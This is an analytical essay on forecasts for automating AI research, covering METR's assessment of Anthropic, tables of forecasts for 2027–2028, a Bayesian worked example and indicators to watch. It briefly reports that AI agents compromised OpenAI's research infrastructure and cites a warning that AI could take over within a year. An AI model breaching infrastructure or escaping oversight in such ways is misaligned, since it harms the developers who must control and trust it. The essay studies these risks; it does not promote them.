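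Once Anthropic releases the models for which METR saw only scores, outsiders can test whether they lie on the steeper line. It will be harder to check what made the line steeper. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put the unredacted report before legislators. A less forceful option would be for a second evaluator to examine the same confidential data and publish its own estimate of AI's share before seeing METR's reasoning. If that estimate were also near 80%, outsiders would have much better grounds for relying on the figure, even without seeing the data.

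## Published forecasts for 2027 and 2028

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). But forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Mowshowitz points out that three dates can differ: when a sufficiently capable AI exists, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change course.

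The table covers the main forecasts open in early December 2026. It includes a survey of experts and superforecasters that METR (2025) published more than a year before the assessment.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
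| Mowshowitz | SAR | Not far below 50% in 2027, and something close to it likely by the end of 2028 | The 2028 part assumes that nobody slows development |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 | Only if the acceleration compounds |
| Davidson | Progress that keeps accelerating after AI automates all AI R&D | Could go either way | Supply of chips stays fixed |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Development stays on its present course |
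| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | According to Mowshowitz |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Previously 2031 |
| METR's survey | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Survey from 2025 |
| Kwa | 99% automation of AI R&D | 2032 (median) | Model from February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Company prediction |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |

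Some of these forecasts are closer than they look. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of SAR in 2027 above 50%, and Mowshowitz puts it slightly below. Kwa's date is later partly because his milestone is harder to reach. A company might prefer AI researchers alone to human researchers without AI even if people still did several per cent of the work better. That would fall short of Kwa's 99%.

### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

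The project's November update starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The simplest way to get this figure is to assume that the effects of AI and other causes multiply. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for a combined factor of 2. Crediting AI with 80% of the added speed would give 1.8 instead.

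The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty about the doubling. If AI's share stayed at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 would put AI's own effect between 1.2 and 2.4.

The group then used six methods to estimate when SAR will arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation |
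| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | AI's share of the work keeps rising along its recent path |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point on the index adds more uplift than the one before |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Progress keeps accelerating without more chips |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | The model is sound, and AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast |

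The research taste method is a simplified version of the group's larger model. It extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line. Its two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The method needs no feedback loop, so someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible could still accept its result if they also believe that AI's research taste is improving as steadily as its benchmark scores.

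The labour uplift method has two known weaknesses. Staff may overstate their uplift, which would make the forecast too early, and an exponential curve may make it too late if AI keeps speeding up its own development. In August, Lifland and colleagues applied a similar method to coding. They extrapolated uplift minus one, so that AI that provides no help counts as zero. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and about twelvefold in the autumn, so uplift minus one rose from 3 to about 11 in roughly seven months, doubling about every 3.7 months. If that continued, and if general uplift is a fair substitute for coding uplift, uplift would pass Kokotajlo's twentyfold mark for the Automated Coder around January 2027.

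If staff overstated both figures by a factor of 1.5, the date would move only to about March. A bigger problem is that the two figures may come from different questions asked of different people. SAR should require a much larger uplift than the Automated Coder, because AI must also replace researchers' judgement.

A rough calculation also reproduces much of the result from Anthropic's automation levels. The ratio of Claude-led research to other research rose at least 35-fold between February and August 2026. If that growth continued at the same rate, Claude would lead 99% of the research by about June 2027. People would still supervise that work, which may be why the group's date is later. The method also has the rating scale's weakness, which is that Claude's share can jump without saving people much time.

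Using the ECI-based method, Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra ECI point has recently been multiplying uplift by a larger factor, and they assume this factor will keep rising steadily. If the staff's reports are accurate, they forecast SAR in December 2027. If AI had instead automated almost nothing a year earlier, the whole speed-up happened within twelve months, so the factor must have risen faster and the forecast moves up to July 2027.

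In Davidson's toy model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if it can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. Davidson is unsure whether it can. The model helps estimate how quickly an intelligence explosion would unfold, but adds little evidence that one will happen.

The full AI Futures Model gives the earliest date. The forecasters kept its existing range of parameters and selected the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the median of those runs, SAR arrives in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the speedup in a typical run from the first selection had grown faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

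The February date deserves the least weight, because a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was very unlikely in the group's August model. Selecting the runs that match that speed-up therefore leaves only a small, unusual minority. If the model misrepresents how research works, those runs may match November by chance and predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

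In the median selected run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

The six results also share much of their evidence. Two of the methods use staff reports, several use METR's assessment, and nearly all the recent data come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress proved less unusual than it looked, most of the dates would move later. The group published quickly and acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

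### What happens if the acceleration compounds

Cotra's forecast of superintelligence within a year is an extrapolation, conditional on better AI speeding up researchers more and more. She considers this a reasonable default assumption, but the result depends heavily on how strong the effect is.

Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace, and companies now complete a year's worth of that progress in six months. If the pace stays doubled, they reach the milestone in five years. If each year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before, they need about 27 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, they need about 12 months. But if research gets harder and each takes 10% longer than the one before, they need about eight years. All four cases begin with the same doubled pace, so METR's estimate is compatible with all of them. Mowshowitz also makes the general point that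 small differences in acceleration can lead to very different dates.

Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than he had expected, because AI already speeds up research more than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. Someone could therefore expect SAR in 2027 without expecting superintelligence to follow within months, although people often draw the two conclusions together.

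According to Mowshowitz, the longtime AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This warning has no stated probability, so a year without a takeover would not prove him wrong. Patel, who hosted Christiano on his podcast, had written that models become more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so his forecast could still be right if it does not arrive in 2027 or 2028.

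Mowshowitz thinks the revisions are in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He suspects that many of the revisions corrected an earlier mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a rapid internal pace for months.

### The companies' own dates

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

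By that definition, the claim is plausible. METR found that public models could complete about half of its checkable tasks that would take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days. But OpenAI's definition includes no success rate. Its own agents completed only 46% of the tasks employees gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. A manager who expected an intern to finish most multi-day assignments would probably say OpenAI missed the target.

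OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). That is less demanding than SAR, which must be worth more to a company than its best human researchers. OpenAI therefore expects a less capable system to arrive later than the AI Futures Project expects SAR, so the two forecasts differ by more than the gap between their dates. However, companies may choose targets they are confident of meeting, and OpenAI could again decide for itself whether it had succeeded.

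Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is harder to score. Redwood Research notes that some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, but that it is unclear how likely Anthropic considers the outcome. Anthropic might also keep its most powerful models private for a while, which would delay public assessment of the prediction.

Redwood Research expected Anthropic's prediction to prove clearly false by the middle of 2027. For early 2027, it expected that AI might make research engineering about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. By November 2026, public models had already reached that success rate on METR's tasks of that length, though a company's real work is messier. Redwood may still be right about Anthropic's prediction, but its own forecast now looks too cautious.

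### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept that AI has sped up research at Anthropic and still doubt that SAR will arrive in 2027. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for companies to train their models on. Naam argues that benchmark designers also favour these tasks because a program can mark the answers right or wrong. Lorica considers the result significant but notes that it may not apply to more complex work. AI could keep improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers while remaining poor at judging which problems are worth solving.

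Evidence from inside OpenAI supports this doubt. The company says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It also expects that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs. OpenAI has little commercial reason to understate its progress, so this warning deserves some weight.

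The evidence for an acceleration also comes mainly from one company. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Naam used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had published less detail than OpenAI. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

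Other sceptics expect AI to spread slowly outside the companies that build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations take decades to adapt to a major technology. This is a good reason to expect a long delay between the development of an AI that could do all white-collar work and its use for all that work. It is weaker evidence about SAR, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it.

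The most aggressive forecasts require four things to be true: the acceleration is real, AI is its main cause, AI's skill carries over to open-ended research, and chip supply does not hold back progress. If each has a 75% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 32%.

### Where the forecasters and sceptics part

Forecasters can reply that their dates do not require all four conditions. The methods based on research taste, labour uplift and automation levels give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 even though they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The conditions are also related. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, it must already be doing useful research work that people had not reduced to well-defined tasks.

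The hardest disagreement to resolve is how far skill on checkable tasks carries over to messier ones. Forecasters who expect it to carry over can point out that models have improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, and have become much better at designing evaluations. AI research also produces many numbers that can be used to check an idea, such as a model's loss after a change to its training, so an AI with mediocre taste could test many ideas and keep those that work. Sceptics can reply that each test uses computing power, and that choosing which number to improve requires judgement.

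Naam's data should count for more here than benchmark trends, because they come from tasks that employees wanted done. One objection he addresses is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would reconcile his figures with METR's assessment, but only comparable data from Anthropic could confirm it.

Compute matters more for what comes after SAR than for SAR itself. A straight-line extrapolation to SAR in 2027 assumes only that progress continues at its present pace. Davidson considers it plausible that compute will cap progress at several times that pace. Such a cap would not affect the extrapolation, but it would make superintelligence within a few months of SAR much less likely. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the twelve months to autumn 2027, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones, and the finding is little help for 2028.

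A reader who distrusts the redacted evidence, and so ignores METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, would have to drop the February 2027 date, which depends directly on that guess. The reader could still extrapolate research taste, labour uplift and automation levels using information that Anthropic or its staff have made public. This would still mean relying on Anthropic's ratings of its own work, but the reader could reasonably keep a date between late 2027 and 2028.

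Public evidence from a second company would help more. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed is inconclusive because it could be a one-time catch-up.

### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these forecasts describe what will happen if companies keep developing AI. Lifland and colleagues state this condition explicitly, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR. Christiano also wants a pause, until alignment and security are much better.

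Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for companies to coordinate on "pacing the frontier", which means limiting how quickly the most capable models improve. In November, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for this purpose. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would give competitors a clearer view of its position.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. For example, if OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would reach 0.70 around April 2027. If the limit were 0.70 and OpenAI did not reach the monitoring milestone until the end of the year, it would have to wait about eight months.

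A limit on loss alone might not delay SAR by that long, because companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but argues that a complete system of limits would have to make up for this weakness. A voluntary limit would also do little about a competitor that ignored it.

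OpenAI's target for March 2028 may depend on such decisions. The company says that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that how it proceeds must depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices.

To get an overall probability from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to account for the chance of one. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. If the two are independent, the overall chance is 48%. They are probably not independent, because companies and governments are most likely to act when SAR looks close. In the extreme case, where a slowdown happens only if SAR would otherwise arrive in 2027, the overall chance falls to 40%.

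A slowdown would also make the usual indicators harder to interpret. Anthropic expects its measurements of AI-led research, oversight and compute use to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. The share of research led by Claude could then fall because Anthropic had chosen to keep people more involved, even if Claude could have done the work. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators could help to establish whether a company has slowed down deliberately or run into difficulty.

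## A worked forecast to the end of 2028

Published forecasts of when AI milestones will occur become outdated as new measurements arrive. A reader can instead keep several hypotheses about the pace of progress, work out what each predicts, and update their probabilities with each new measurement. The probabilities and thresholds in this example are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the arithmetic.

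### Three hypotheses

The baseline is Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when its internal capability index (AECI) rose by about 15 points a year. The deadline is the end of 2028, and the rule compares the leading company's pace over the preceding twelve months with that baseline.

- **Reversion:** progress returns to roughly its 2024–25 pace, below about 22 points a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts something similar for time horizons.
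- **Steady:** progress holds at about twice the baseline. AI supplies enough extra labour to offset the rising difficulty of research, but not enough to speed it up further.
- **Compounding:** progress keeps accelerating until AI does nearly all AI R&D, because each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

Suppose a reader starts with 30% on reversion, 45% on steady and 25% on compounding. Steady gets the highest probability because recent trends have been the best guide over a year or two. Reversion gets 30% because METR found a smaller acceleration once it included other developers, and because some possible causes of the speed-up are temporary. Compounding gets 25%, above the 18% that past trend breaks suggest for a new acceleration, because AI now contributes to its own development. All three assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose.

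### What each predicts for the time horizon

If the best public models' 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 doubles every d months, then after m months

horizon = 27 hours × 2^(m/d)

December 2027 is 13 months later and December 2028 is 25 months later.

| Hypothesis | Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | 7 months | 98 hours | 320 hours |
| Steady | 3.6 months | 330 hours | 3,300 hours |
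| Compounding | 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 510 hours | 66,000 hours |

The doubling time shrinks under compounding because better models help to find the next improvement. If a fixed gain in capability doubles the horizon and research keeps getting faster, each doubling takes less time than the last. In this example each takes 10% less, so the doublings take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and so on, falling to about 2.3 months by December 2027. Even infinitely many of these doublings add up to only 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in November 2029. It would stop applying before then, either because AI could complete any task people can set or because something such as a chip shortage had ended the acceleration. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the horizon would be about 1,400 hours in December 2027 and the formula would break down in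 May 2028.

Forecasts this far ahead have wide ranges. Cotra's January 2026 forecast on Planned Obsolescence put the 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of 2026 at about 0.6 and 1.7 times the median. The same proportional spread would put December 2027 between 61 and 163 hours in the reversion scenario and between 206 and 550 in the steady scenario. A good measurement could distinguish those two, but a result of 510 hours would fit both the steady and compounding scenarios. By December 2028, the steady and compounding forecasts would differ by a factor of twenty.

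The seven-month doubling time is also a poor match for 2024–25, because it comes from METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, and the horizons of models released since 2024 have doubled every three to four months. Progress could therefore return to its 2024–25 pace with little slowdown in the horizon's growth. A horizon near 98 hours would be strong evidence that progress had returned to that pace, but one near 330 hours would be only weak evidence that it hadn't.

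Horizons could also accelerate without any speed-up in research. Todd describes a common argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too. One of his readers replied that a junior developer who can finish multi-week tasks may still be unable to guide a million-line project. If the argument Todd describes is right, a shrinking doubling time is good evidence for compounding only when the capability indices also accelerate.

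By then METR may be able to publish only a lower limit, because timing people on enough 330-hour tasks would take tens of thousands of hours.

The same extrapolation gives dates for the Automated Coder. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon it requires from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches a working year (about 2,000 hours) in late 2031 under reversion, mid-2029 under steady and autumn 2028 under compounding. An extrapolation from the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave early 2027. The choice of indicator can therefore move the forecast date by more than two years even at the same pace, which is a reason to update on the pace itself.

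### Updating on one reading

Suppose AECI rises by at least 35 points during 2027. The steady hypothesis predicts a rise of about 29, so a rise this large would need an unusually strong model or an upward measurement error. The likelihood is the chance of seeing a rise this large if a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

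| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of the reading | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Steady | 45% | 25% | 11.25% | 37% |
| Compounding | 25% | 70% | 17.5% | 58% |

The products add up to 30.25%, the probability the reader should have given this reading beforehand. If the index rose by less than 35 points, the likelihoods would be 95%, 75% and 30%, and the new probabilities would be 41%, 48% and 11%. The two possible new probabilities for compounding, 58% and 11%, average 25% when weighted by the chance of each outcome, which matches the original probability. A reader who expects to become more confident in compounding whatever the result has therefore made a mistake.

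The hypotheses can also give a probability for an event. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 under reversion, 35% under steady and 90% under compounding. The overall chance starts at 40%. It rises to 65% after a gain of at least 35 points and falls to 29% after a smaller one. In his August forecast, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, according to Lifland and colleagues.

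### Two readings from one company

Suppose Anthropic also reports that Claude leads more than 90% of its research, and the reader gives this the same likelihoods of 5%, 25% and 70%. Multiplying again would raise the probability of compounding from 58% to 81%. This assumes that, under each hypothesis, the first reading doesn't change the probability of the second.

The assumption that the two readings are independent fails here, because one strong model would both raise the index and lead more of the research, and Anthropic's own models rate how much research Claude leads. Once the index has jumped, the second reading is likely under each of the three hypotheses. If its likelihoods are then 80%, 85% and 95%, the probability of compounding rises only to 61%, so most of the apparent gain from the second reading came from counting the same evidence twice.

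A similar reading from another company would be more informative. OpenAI included its models' ECI scores in a November report on research acceleration, so readers can now compare two companies' internal trends. The two trends are not fully independent, because the companies buy similar chips and learn from each other's methods.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI R&D and what effects this has. They warn that many are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already happened. Tests of research skill can give earlier warning, but it is hard to tell from a test score how much of a company's work will change.

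A lagging indicator can mislead when a new measurement is taken as evidence of the current pace. In spring 2026, Todd wanted to know whether Claude Mythos Preview was the start of an acceleration. He expected an 80% time horizon of about six hours if the model's lead on Anthropic's index was real, but in May METR measured about three hours. A reader who relied on this test would have lowered the probability of an acceleration six months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

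Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics concern what a company puts into research:

- **Researcher time** is the share of the week that people spend on each activity. A shift from writing code and running experiments to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, although a change in a company's priorities could also cause one.
- **Compute distribution** is how a company divides its chips among training, experiments, its own AI agents and customers. If its own agents' share grows faster than its customers' share, growth of the business is a poor explanation.
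- **Capital share** is compute as a percentage of all R&D spending. Suppose compute makes up 80%. If compute spending quadruples while other costs double, the share rises to 89%, even if the extra chips only train larger models.
- **Headcount** should eventually fall if AI replaces researchers. Before that, people may become more valuable because they do the work that AI cannot, so hiring could continue until shortly before full automation.

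Chan and colleagues also propose tracking software efficiency, which measures the pace of progress more directly but could keep improving while the best achievable score stayed the same.

The work that AI still cannot do is the most important thing to watch for signs of compounding. Chan and colleagues note that a company could automate almost everything and still depend on people for one step, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that step might barely change the metrics but greatly speed up progress. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what coding agents wrote in August 2026, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Rapid change in either figure would be an early sign of compounding.

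Total agent use is much less informative. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and its median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend in that spending. If the median kept doubling monthly, it would pass $2.4 million per researcher per day within a year. Growth has to slow under all three hypotheses, so a slowdown in agent use would not be evidence for reversion.

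### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annualised rate.

Some of that acceleration comes from adding together the revenues of companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Forecasters should therefore track OpenAI and Anthropic separately.

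Chips also limit revenue. Lifland and colleagues found that a leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. At 30 points a year, revenue would therefore grow a hundredfold annually. Anthropic briefly came close in early 2026, when its revenue tripled in a quarter, but Todd doubted that this could last because there was not enough compute. Revenue could grow at about the same rate in the steady and compounding scenarios, so it may not distinguish between them. It is more useful for detecting reversion, particularly if Anthropic's growth falls to OpenAI's rate of three- to fourfold a year while chips are easy to rent.

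Chip rental prices help show whether chips are the constraint. They used to fall by about 30% a year, so their rise in early 2026 left them nearly 50% above the old trend. If revenue growth slows while prices keep rising, a chip shortage is a better explanation than weak demand. But customers and AI researchers both use chips, so high prices alone are not evidence that research has accelerated.

### Readings to watch

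The table gives readings for December 2027, with growth rates over the preceding year. It leaves out staff surveys and counts of code, since both tend to overstate the gain from AI.

| Measure | Timing | Publisher and latest value | Favours reversion | Favours steady | Favours compounding | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed evaluations | Leading | METR: near the pass mark, none useful to staff | Still none useful | Some useful | As good as the staff's own | Few tasks, graded by opinion |
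| Research that AI leads | Leading | Anthropic: 26% (August 2026) | Below 50% | 50% to 90% | Above 90%, much of it without supervision | One new skill can shift many tasks at once |
| Pretraining loss | Leading | OpenAI: about 0.76 (November 2026) | About 0.74 | Below 0.70 | Below 0.60 | A long catch-up looks like acceleration |
| AECI | Current | METR: about 29 points a year | About 15 | About 29 | Over 35 and rising | Models have nearly mastered many of its benchmarks |
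| ECI of public models | Lagging | Epoch AI: 16.6 points a year | About 17 | 25 to 33 | Over 33 and rising | Companies may hold back their best models |
| 50% time horizon | Lagging | Kinniment and colleagues: up to 27 hours | About 98 hours | About 330 hours | Over 500 hours, with shorter doublings | Few tasks are long enough |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | Lagging | Naam: about 12 minutes (September 2026) | About 50 minutes | About 3.5 hours | A working day or more | Some requests are impossible |
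| Researcher time | Lagging | OpenAI: reported in November 2026 | Mostly hands-on work | Mostly directing and checking AI | Mostly setting goals | Priorities change too |
| Compute for a company's own agents | Lagging | No regular publisher | Grows no faster than customers' use | Grows faster | Overtakes customers' use | More efficient models need fewer chips |
| Capital share | Lagging | No regular publisher | Flat | Rises slowly | Approaches 100% | Larger training runs also raise it |
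| Research headcount | Lagging | Public profiles and company reports | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Grows, then falls sharply | Funding also affects hiring |
| Revenue | Lagging | Todd: 8× a year (early 2026) | 3× to 4× | 5× to 10× | 5× to 10× | Chips can limit sales |

The figures for OpenAI's real tasks assume that horizons double every seven months or every 3.6 months, starting from September 2026. If benchmark horizons reach 330 hours while horizons on real tasks remain below an hour, the benchmarks will have become a poor guide to how much research AI can take over.

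### When a company slows down or goes quiet

A deliberate slowdown can look like reversion. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement. If its index then rises by only 15 points in 2027, the delay may be the reason, so the small rise would justify moving less probability to reversion than it otherwise would.

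The effect a reader sees also depends on whether they track one class of models or all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further. Over the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models but 17% more for other models. That increase made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total barely changed.

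Companies may also stop publishing. How much this changes the forecast depends on how likely the silence would be under each hypothesis. A company may want to keep its methods from competitors, more so if progress is compounding, but it might equally want to hide poor results. If the chance of silence is 20% under reversion, 20% under steady and 35% under compounding, then silence raises the probability of compounding from 25% to 37%, about a third of the shift from the 35-point reading.

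The significance of a company's silence also depends on which measure it stops reporting. Chan and colleagues consider benchmark results low in sensitivity and compute use high. Many leading companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, so another company doing the same would be little evidence of anything. Benchmark scores usually help to sell models, so a company that stops publishing them is more likely to have weak scores. OpenAI has said it plans to keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement, so it would need a stronger reason to stop than a company that had announced no such plan.

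Some gaps may reflect limited capacity, which METR warns can make it measure a model late or skip it. Evaluators also retire tests that models have mastered. The last published value is then a lower limit, and a reader who treats it as current will mistake the end of testing for a slowdown in progress.
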